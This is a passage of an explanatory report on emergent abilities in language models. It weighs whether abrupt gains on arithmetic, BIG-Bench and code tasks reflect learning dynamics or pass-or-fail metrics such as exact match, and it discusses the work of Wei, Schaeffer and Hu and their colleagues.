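# Abrupt gains in language models: learning dynamics or the choice of metric?

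## What a jump is, and two ways to get one

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words or single digits) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training uses gradient descent, which shifts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, slightly after each batch of text to make the correct next tokens more probable. When developers began to compare models of very different sizes, they saw jumps on some tasks. A jump is a rise from near-guessing to clear success over a short range of training time, data or model size. Researchers disagree about what causes jumps, which may come from both the way a model learns and the way people grade its answers.

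### Loss, checkpoints and scores

The basic measure of a language model is its pretraining loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over general text. The loss on a token is 0.69 when that probability is one half, 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, and zero when it is one.

This average falls very regularly as models grow. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the relation as

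L(X) = L∞ + A · X^(−α)

Here X is the quantity being scaled, which can be the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, or the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). L∞ is the lower limit on the loss however large X gets, and researchers fit A and α to a given family of models. Each tenfold increase in X multiplies the gap between the loss and L∞ by 10^(−α), so an exponent of 0.05 would remove about 11 per cent of the gap. Such a curve is called a scaling law, and a developer can fit one to a few small training runs to forecast the loss of a larger one.

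To see when a model learns something, researchers save copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. They may also repeat the whole run with another seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Pythia, a family of openly published models, includes both checkpoints and repeated runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Every run has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

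Loss on general text does not show whether a model can add or translate, so researchers also score models on tasks. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the model rates the correct option above every other. Both have a pass mark, whereas a continuous score changes gradually with the model's probabilities. One example is log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Another is the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities over the options and the correct answer, where lower is better. The table below shows a worked example for an invented question with four options.

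| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.34, 0.17, 0.13 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Log probability | −1.20 | −1.02 |
| Brier score | 0.68 | 0.57 |

A small change in the model can take its accuracy on a single question from zero to 100%. On a test of a thousand questions, the score usually still rises gradually, because the model starts getting different questions right at different times. The score jumps only if the model starts getting many of them right at about the same time.

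### The 2022 definition and its catalogue

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, where they call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some critical size and then climbs well above chance. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the curve of the smaller models.

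Their catalogue has two parts. One covers tasks that a model does after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training. The other covers techniques that do nothing, or do harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, is the best known of these. A few entries give the range:

| Task or technique | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared | Training FLOPs |
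|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, an exam on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling word senses apart | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chain-of-thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
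| Written working for 8-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The smallest and largest entries differ more than ten-thousandfold in parameters, so there is no single size at which models "become capable". Wei and colleagues examined 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, and found jumps in fewer than a third. Two of the researchers sorted the scaling curves by eye. They counted 67 tasks that jumped, 58 that improved smoothly and 45 on which no model of the time beat guessing; the other 40 were too noisy or did not track scale. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. They were surprised that a fairly low share of arithmetic tasks did, since some of the earliest examples of jumps were sums.

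These jumps were puzzling because the same models' loss improved smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had already noted that general performance improves smoothly and predictably with scale, while performance on a specific task can change abruptly.

### Two explanations

The first explanation attributes the jump to how the model is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that, for fixed model outputs, emergent abilities appear because of the researcher's choice of metric. The model's probability for each correct token improves smoothly, but a score with a pass mark hides the improvement until the model is nearly good enough to pass. Long answers strengthen this effect because a small chance of error on each token compounds over the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao,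 2026) gives the simplest version. If a hidden score grows steadily with the logarithm of scale, and the researcher reports only whether it has passed a threshold, the reported result goes from 0 to 1 in one step. This report uses the term metric-induced emergence for this effect.

The rival explanation puts the jump in the skill. Gradient descent may make almost no headway on a skill for a long time, then acquire most of it quickly, then level off, so that skill strength follows an S-shaped curve. This is dynamics-driven abruptness, and a continuous score should show it too. Baherwani and colleagues report such a case: while a Pythia model trained, its probability for the correct next token stayed very small and then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints. New attention patterns appeared in the same interval. (An attention pattern is the choice of earlier tokens that one part of the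 model reads when it predicts the next one.)

A jump on a single task can come from both the learning dynamics and the metric. If the probability of getting each digit right rises along an S-shaped curve, an exact-match score over five digits will stay near zero for much of that rise and then make a steep increase look steeper. Wei and colleagues may have found such a mixture in their own data. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped, they plotted the loss on the correct answers beside the usual scores. On all six, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still near chance, so the scores had hidden real progress. But on the three tasks that require a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the scale where the scores took off. They call this bend an "elbow", and pass-or-fail scoring can't have caused it, because the loss doesn't depend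 on how answers are scored.

They concluded that harsh scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely right. That argument is weaker than it looks because classification also has a pass mark. The model has to rate the correct option highest, as in the invented question above.

### Distinctions that the debate runs together

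A curve over training time follows one model as it trains, while a curve over model size compares separately trained models, usually at the end of training. The debate often treats the two as one phenomenon. They are linked, but the link has to be argued for. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models, on average, acquired the tested skills earlier in training than smaller ones. If a skill arrives abruptly at step 200,000 in a small model and at step 100,000 in a larger one, and both runs stop at step 143,000, a plot against size shows failure and then success, even though the small model would have learned the skill with more training. Comparisons across sizes also reflect any other differences between the models. Wei and colleagues note that on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with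 175 billion did not. They suspect that better data and design explain the difference.

Sharpness and unpredictability are also separate properties, though Schaeffer and colleagues observe that the interest in emergent abilities rests on both. Researchers failed to predict the jump on Word in Context. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on this test at any size, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. PaLM, which kept the same general design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters. But some sharp changes can be predicted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a method by Snell and colleagues that fine-tunes small models on a task so that the jump appears in weaker models, then measures how far the jump shifts with the amount of fine-tuning data. Using only small models, the method predicts whether a capability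 will have appeared in models trained with up to four times more compute. Unpredictability matters more for safety than sharpness does. As Barez and colleagues point out, if a capability can arrive with a little more training, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model.

A model's average loss over all text can barely change while its performance on one task jumps, because the task may depend on very few tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten thousand. If the model learns it suddenly and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5, the average loss falls by 0.00045, which is too little to notice on a plot. Barez and colleagues cite a model of scaling by Michaud and colleagues in which language models learn many discrete skills, each perhaps abruptly, but the total loss still declines smoothly because the skills occur in the data at very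 different frequencies. A smooth scaling law is therefore not evidence that individual skills improve smoothly.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the two explanations apart in a particular case. The most direct is whether the jump also appears in a continuous score, such as log probability or the Brier score. If that score rises gradually where accuracy jumps, the pass mark produced the jump. If the continuous score jumps too, the pass mark cannot be the full explanation.

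A jump may disappear under finer measurement, partly because the models plotted can be far apart in size. In the data that Wei and colleagues used, the Gopher family has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has none between 13 billion and 175 billion. A score that rose steadily across either gap would look like a jump on the plot. Training checkpoints leave smaller gaps, but a change "between two checkpoints" in Pythia may have taken up to 1,000 steps. Short tests can also hide small gains. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will score exactly zero on a hundred-question test about nine times in ten, and one of the six LaMDA tasks had only 32 questions. Zhao adds that a test which mixes easy and hard questions should be split, because scores on the easy part can stagnate or get worse while scores on the hard part improve, so the total seems to stall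 and then suddenly rise.

Repeating a training run with new seeds can show whether a jump comes from the task or from one lucky run. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same skill appeared at widely different times in different runs, and sometimes never appeared in smaller models. But Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and colleagues in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, with some runs far off. The results may differ because Baherwani and colleagues based their main analysis on single prompts, while a benchmark averages over many. A curve with only one run at each model size cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

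The last test is whether something inside the model changes at the same time. Researchers look for a change such as a new attention pattern, then remove it to see whether the skill disappears, or copy it into an earlier checkpoint to see whether the skill appears. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) rely heavily on this kind of evidence in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argue that an accuracy curve, whether smooth or abrupt, cannot establish emergence without an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. A positive result is strong evidence, but a negative one is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe small networks, trained on modular arithmetic, in which the mechanism for the general solution grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed near chance and then jumped. They also report controlled experiments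 in which many attention heads (the units that carry attention patterns) each changed gradually but their combined effect was sharp.

### The question in 2026

Recent overviews no longer treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive. The textbook account has changed least. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Wei and colleagues' definition, then Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. Zhao and Ren allow for both scoring thresholds and changes in the learned computation, and recommend comparing several kinds of measurement across model sizes and seeds.

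In their survey, Berti and colleagues lean more towards the view that jumps are real. Their evidence includes work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much a model memorised, both as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose. These transitions appeared in validation loss, which has no pass/fail threshold. The survey also reports contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found the classic sharp transition with size on none of the twelve. Pooling thousands of models with different data and training recipes would blur a jump that came at a different size in each family, which weakens this evidence against real jumps.

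Barez and colleagues most plainly argue the middle position, that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations during single runs. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Zhao agrees that some reported jumps are real and that many are at least partly due to the metric or the mix of questions, and lists telling them apart among the open problems of deep learning theory.

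## Multi-digit arithmetic across the GPT-3 models

Some of the first jumps that researchers noticed in language models were in arithmetic, and the best-known argument that such jumps come from the scoring later used arithmetic too. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model saw a few solved examples and then answered 2,000 random problems of each type. Only exactly correct answers counted. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of every other type. The largest solved all the two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit additions, 25.5% of four-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

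Memorisation probably does not explain these scores. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. (A later section covers how models learn to carry.)

In their 2023 NeurIPS paper, Schaeffer and colleagues made arithmetic their main test because earlier papers had featured it prominently and anyone could query the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's interface. They aimed to show that a smooth improvement on each digit is enough to produce a jump in the score.

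### From token loss to exact match

The argument starts from a scaling law for the loss on a single token of the answer:

token loss = (c/N)^a

Here N is the number of parameters, a is a positive exponent, and c is the model size at which the loss equals 1. (The paper has the same expression as (N/c)^α, with a negative α.) Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the per-token probability is

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

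Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then

exact match = p^L = exp(−L · (c/N)^a)

For a five-token answer, per-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 give exact-match scores of about 0.03, 0.17, 0.59 and 0.77. Raising the per-token probability from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.14 to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.42.

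Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises. The table below applies both formulas to the four GPT-3 sizes that they could query. The exponent of 0.5 and the largest model's per-token probability of 0.9 are illustrative.

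| Parameters | Per-token probability | Exact match on 5 tokens | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.09 | 0.00001 | 4.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.29 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.58 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| 175 billion | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Measured by exact match, the two smallest models look unable to add, the third barely can, and the largest is right more than half the time. Edit distance falls by 1 to 1.6 tokens with each increase in model size.

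A small test set exaggerates the contrast. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in the table would most likely score zero on 100 questions, but would get about four of 2,000 right. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore attribute apparent jumps to the metric, too few test questions to measure small models, and too few large models on the plot.

### Tests on four models

They then had the real models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers with different metrics.

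Exact match showed a jump when the answer had four or five digits, while token edit distance showed steady improvement on the same answers from each model size to the next. Roughly as the formulas predict, edit distance grew in proportion to the number of digits, and exact match fell by a similar factor for each extra digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance even on exact match.

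This last result is the hardest to dispute. It removes the flat stretch at zero, one of the two features that make a curve look like a jump. The evidence that improvement is smooth is weaker because it comes from only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two. Digit accuracy could have risen gradually across that gap or sharply within a small part of it, and the plot would look the same. The paper also calls the models the "InstructGPT/GPT-3" family. InstructGPT models had extra training to follow instructions, so the curves may not reflect pretraining alone.

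The earlier *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) measured the probability that GPT-3 models of increasing size gave to each possible answer to 6 times 4. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones shifted probability towards multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, although the researchers also saw distinct "phases of learning". This is only one easy question, but its answer is too short for compounding to matter much, and it shows that a smooth loss curve can accompany a change in what the model is doing.

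### How steep the formula really is

Schaeffer and colleagues present longer answers as the source of sharpness. Their own formula gives a different result on the logarithmic size axis that they and most other researchers use. The factor L can move inside the power:

L · (c/N)^a = (L^(1/a) · c/N)^a

The curve for an L-token answer is therefore the same as for a one-token answer, with c multiplied by L^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, so the rise is no steeper. With a = 0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to score as well on a five-token answer as a smaller model does on a one-token answer.

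The same property affects the comparison with edit distance. Under the formula, the share of correct tokens follows the one-token curve, so it rises exactly as steeply as exact match, but at smaller model sizes. The two columns in the table look different because the four models cover most of the rise in the share of correct tokens and only about the first half of the rise in exact match.

Requiring many things to go right at once does make a curve steeper on other axes. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak plots the chance that k coins all land heads against the chance that one does, and the curves get steeper near the top as k grows. But his horizontal axis is the probability for a single coin, whereas the GPT-3 plots use the logarithm of model size. Compounding makes exact match more sensitive to p when p is already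 high. Whether that produces a jump with scale depends on how quickly p reaches high values as models grow.

The exponent a sets that speed. Exact match is 10% when L times the token loss is 2.30, and 90% when it is 0.105. To raise exact match from 10% to 90%, the token loss must therefore fall by a factor of 21.9, whatever the length of the answer, and the model must grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/a).

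| Exponent a | Growth in size from 10% to 90% exact match | Rightward shift for a 5-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 480 times | 25 times |
| 0.076 | 4 × 10¹⁷ times | 1.6 × 10⁹ times |

The last exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which measured it for average loss on general text. With that exponent, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. The largest GPT-3 model is 1,400 times the size of the smallest, but even over that range, nobody would have seen a jump on exact match or any other metric if the loss on arithmetic tokens had followed the average trend.

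Brown and colleagues' published scores allow a rough estimate of the exponent that arithmetic would need. Exact match on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80.2% as the model grew 13.5-fold. Under the formula, that gain requires an exponent of at least 0.9, about twelve times the average exponent. Two-digit subtraction rose from about 50% to 98.9%, which requires an exponent of about 1.6. The number of tokens cancels out of the calculation, so these estimates don't depend on any assumption about answer length.

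These figures may be too high. The formula treats p as the chance that the model writes the correct token, which is true if the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If it always writes the most probable token instead, a digit is right only when the correct token is the most probable one, so a small change in probability can turn a wrong digit into a right one. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted results for both settings. In the second, even edit distance counts digits as right or wrong, so it does not directly measure the model's probabilities.

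Some gap between arithmetic and average loss is expected, because few tokens in general text are the digits of sums. Henighan and colleagues also trained separate models only on maths problems and found that the loss fell with different exponents at different levels of difficulty. But the formula takes a as given. It shows how a fast improvement in accuracy on each digit becomes a late rise in exact match, but it doesn't explain why that accuracy improves so fast. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one possible reason when they discuss work by Caballero and colleagues, who model scaling with power laws that change slope at certain points. A jump would then be a real break in the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some jumps could come from such breaks and others from metrics.

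### Digits are not alike

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that their independence assumption is false, but they defend using it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. In an appendix, they add that the assumption of a constant error rate per token is also false.

When a model samples its answer to a question, the probability of the correct answer is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it, so independence is not the main problem for a single question. The main problem is that the formula uses a single p for every digit and every question. For example, if a model answers half the questions perfectly and gets every digit wrong on the rest, its digit accuracy and exact match are both 0.5, but the formula would predict an exact match of 0.03 for five digits.

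Digits within an answer also differ. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters both confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064. Calculating that digit requires most of the multiplication, and such models most likely cannot multiply three-digit numbers in general. The researchers doubt that the models used a multiplication algorithm to get the digit.

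Edit distance is weaker evidence when some digits are harder to predict than others. Suppose a model gets each of the first four digits of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.99, but the fifth with probability only 0.05 because it depends on a step the model has not learned. If the model suddenly learns that step and the fifth probability rises to 0.9, exact match jumps from 0.05 to 0.86, while average digit accuracy rises only from 0.80 to 0.97. A score that combines all the digits, as edit distance does, can therefore make a real jump on one digit look mild. Exact match can have the opposite effect and make a mild improvement look like a jump. Plotting the probability of each digit position separately would distinguish the two cases. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the 2023 paper, described this idea to Quanta Magazine for *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected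 Skills?*, asking how well the model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

### Jumps across BIG-Bench

If metrics cause jumps, jumps should cluster under particular metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on BIG-Bench, using published scores for many model families because they could not query most of the models. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the overall change in performance by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). Five models with scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60 have an emergence score of 60, while a steady climb from 0 to 0.60 over five models gives 4. The calculation uses model sizes only to order the models, so a 26-fold gap in size counts as one step, the same as a twofold gap.

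At most five of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible jumps. Because a high score only suggests a jump, the researchers also used a list that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, had annotated by hand. On that list, jumps appeared under four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If most tasks rely on them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The researchers' follow-up is more informative because it holds the task and the models fixed. They took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. (Multiple-choice scoring has complications of its own, which a later section takes up.)

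They also warn that some jumps could appear by chance because BIG-Bench allows so many combinations of task, metric and model family. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though their figures multiply to roughly 90,000. The smaller number is still large enough for noise to produce some jumps.

### The dispute over partial credit

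Wei and colleagues had tried a similar test in 2022 and got a different result. They plotted performance on three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer and had shown a jump, using every metric BIG-Bench supplied. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference answer, and BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, all of which give credit for partly correct answers. The jump appeared under every metric, which supported their view that harsh scoring was not the full explanation.

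In their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues answer that some partial-credit metrics also change abruptly. BLEU checks how many sequences of one, two, three and four words match the reference, then takes a geometric mean, so a zero for any of the four lengths makes the whole score zero. The three-word sentence "hello there general" scores zero against itself because it contains no four-word sequence. One version of ROUGE can combine matches from several reference answers, which favours models that already make few errors. In simulations, both metrics fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1.

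The objection correctly shows that BLEU and ROUGE could have produced jumps, but not that they did so on these three tasks, and the appendix does not cover BLEURT. Token loss is a better test of whether a jump is real, and LaMDA's loss had shown an elbow on three written-answer tasks. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later blog post by Wei, reports that the loss was "slightly smoother" than the exact-match score on the arithmetic task, but still had a large kink on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. So by Wei's own reading, arithmetic is the weaker of these two examples of a real jump.

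### Jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on a standard collection of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new score, the share of images a network rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this score stayed low and then rose sharply.

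Two further experiments used metrics that compound errors the way exact match does. In one, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to classify handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single images rose steadily with model size. When they got credit only for classifying every image in a short sequence correctly, their scores appeared to jump. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, gave a similar result on handwritten digits.

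These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump without any sudden change in the network. They cannot show how often this happened in published work, because the researchers chose the scores and cutoffs to produce the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some of the abilities previously reported.

### Which score matters, and whether it predicts anything

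Wei's main reply is that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants the exact answer, 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei considers partial credit for it unhelpful and any rule for awarding it arbitrary. On this view, the jump in exact match is just as important even if edit distance improves smoothly.

Barak accepts much of the 2023 argument and reaches a compatible conclusion. In his analogy, an athlete's jump height improves steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. He still thinks that not all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, have many steps that must all succeed. Researchers often don't know how to break such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, so they could forecast a model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

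If exact match were a known function of a smooth quantity, researchers could forecast that quantity from small models and calculate when exact match would rise. Wei agreed that such a method would be very significant, but had seen no substantial evidence for one. The loss curves in the 2022 paper did not show when the scores would rise sharply. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper gives no way to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

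In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that benchmark designers had chosen accuracy before anyone knew how models would scale, whereas researchers picked edit distance afterwards to make a known jump disappear. Another replied that partial credit is a natural idea, and that if edit distance and the Brier score had not simply been chosen to fit past results, they should keep showing gradual progress on most future benchmarks. The first commenter asked what those metrics had successfully predicted so far.

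Baherwani and colleagues later found sharp rises in correct-token probability in Pythia models, both across model sizes and during training. Their finding counts against a broad version of that forecast, in which continuous scores generally remove jumps. It does not settle the GPT-3 case, because the models and tasks were different.

### What caused the arithmetic jump

The scoring explains a good part of the abrupt gain in arithmetic. Exact match hid real progress in the smaller GPT-3 models, and larger test sets revealed some of it even with the same metric. Most of the visible rise also occurred between the two largest models, which are far apart in size. "Metric-induced emergence" accurately describes the flat stretch near zero and the late success on longer answers.

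Compounding does not fully explain the climb. Under the 2023 formula, three-digit addition could improve as it did only if the loss on its digits fell far faster than average loss, and compounding cannot cause that. Something about how the models learned arithmetic must have caused it, perhaps helped by the threshold for counting each digit as correct. It is still unknown whether GPT-3's accuracy on the digits improved steadily or in a burst, because the evidence comes from only four finished models and averages the scores over digits.

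## Code generation and long tasks, where every step must be right

A short program can contain dozens of tokens, and a single wrong one can make it fail its tests, so errors should compound in code as they do in arithmetic. The four GPT-3 models in the arithmetic tests were too few to show how success grows while it is still close to zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, trained their own models and measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000. They kept the pass-or-fail score because they think smoother substitutes reveal too little about how often the model solves the problem, which is what people want to know.

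### Sampling until an answer passes

Their method, PassUntil, takes one question at a time. The model writes an answer by sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a program checks it before the model writes the next. Sampling stops when r answers have passed. If the model needed K attempts, its estimated chance of success is

success = r/K

A model whose second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000 scores 2/40,000, or 1 in 20,000. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the success probability that makes the observed result most likely. If the true probability is P, the chance of r correct answers in K attempts is proportional to P^r · (1 − P)^(K−r), which peaks at P = r/K.

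Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. They stopped after 10,000 attempts per question on code and 100,000 on other tasks. By comparison, a test that takes one answer to each of 164 questions cannot register any score between zero and 0.6%.

A small r makes the estimate noisy and, for rare successes, too high on average, because one lucky early pass gives a large value. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000 with r = 1 and about 2 in 1,000 with r = 2. Small models clearly succeed sometimes, but the exact shape of the curve near zero is less certain.

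Multiplying the token probabilities of a reference answer gives the probability of only one token sequence. A programming problem usually has many correct solutions, and a model can write even a single solution with different tokens. For example, the string "123" can be one token or several.

### The models and the tasks

The researchers trained two series of models, each with seven sizes from about 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. All had similar proportions and about 20 training tokens per parameter. One series learned only from code, the other from a mixture of code and general text. The three main tasks were:

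- HumanEval, 164 programming problems on which an answer passes only if it passes every test supplied with the problem
- Emoji Movie, which asks for the name of a film from a row of emojis
- Date Understanding, which asks questions such as what tomorrow's date is.

Emoji Movie was already a standard example of an emergent ability. In a pilot, four small public models solved most questions from the last two tasks when allowed up to 10,000 attempts, although they seemed unable to solve them with one.

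Lucky guesses matter when success rates are this low. Some film titles are common words, such as "It", and a weak model can produce them by chance. Success on these questions hardly depended on model size, so the researchers removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions. They also removed three date questions that needed no reasoning about dates.

PassUntil only works on tasks where random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests. With four options, guessing already scores 25%, so an improvement of 1 in 100,000 is too small to detect. PassUntil also measures only random sampling, so it doesn't show how a model would do if it always wrote its most probable answer.

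### Why compounding predicts a straight line

If the loss on every token of the answer falls with the same exponent, the compounding formula from the arithmetic section can be written

success = exp(−k · N^(−a))

where N and a are again the number of parameters and the exponent, and k combines the constants for all the tokens. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

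log(−log(success)) = log k − a · log N

This is a straight line in log N with slope −a, and a longer answer only raises it.

Since −log(success) is the total loss on the answer, the double logarithm is the log of that loss, and the graph is an ordinary scaling-law plot. The table shows an invented case in which each tenfold increase in size halves the loss.

| Parameters | Loss on the answer | Success | log(−log(success)) |
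|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 10 | 0.005% | 2.30 |
| 300 million | 5 | 0.7% | 1.61 |
| 3 billion | 2.5 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 30 billion | 1.25 | 29% | 0.22 |

The last column falls by about 0.69 from each row to the next, even though success seems to rise abruptly after 300 million parameters. With PassUntil, researchers can check whether real models follow a similar linear trend even when their success rates are tiny.

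On all three tasks they nearly did. Hu and colleagues then fitted the curve to the six smaller models of each series and predicted the score of the largest. Their simpler version used one curve for the whole test. The other fitted a separate curve to each question, because success rates rise faster on some questions than on others, and averaged the predictions. On one HumanEval problem, success rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, while on another it was zero for the three smallest models and 0.8% at 1.5 billion. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, the researchers extrapolated the loss on its reference answer and converted the predicted loss into a success rate, using the relation between loss and success on easier questions.

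| Task and training data | Measured at 2.4 billion | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed data | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed data | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed data | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first row contains the paper's best-known result, a prediction for code that missed by only 0.05%. Some of that precision must be luck. The same method missed by about 3% on HumanEval with the other series, 2% on dates and 19% on films, where the single curve did better. A forecast that missed by a few per cent would still be useful, but these forecasts extrapolate only a short way. The largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next, and it still fails about 94% of the time on code. The data do not cover the steep part of the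 curve, where a jump would be visible in an ordinary test.

### Curves that bend towards faster gains

Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the curve bent downwards instead of following the line, so log(−log(success)) was a concave function of log N. Since lower values on this graph mean higher success, the gains were speeding up relative to the scaling law. The researchers call this accelerated emergence.

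The other three tasks lacked data at one or two sizes because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The evidence for acceleration is also limited, with 20 questions per task and at most seven models. Only the plain date task improved very smoothly. On a task that uses the minus sign for addition (10 − 10 = 20), the trend partly reversed.

Researchers had often suggested that emergent abilities come from tasks with many steps. Hu and colleagues prove that this cannot explain the acceleration, even if the steps improve at different rates. Suppose step i adds a loss of k_i · N^(−a_i). The curve is then the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

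log(−log(success)) = log Σ k_i · exp(−a_i · log N)

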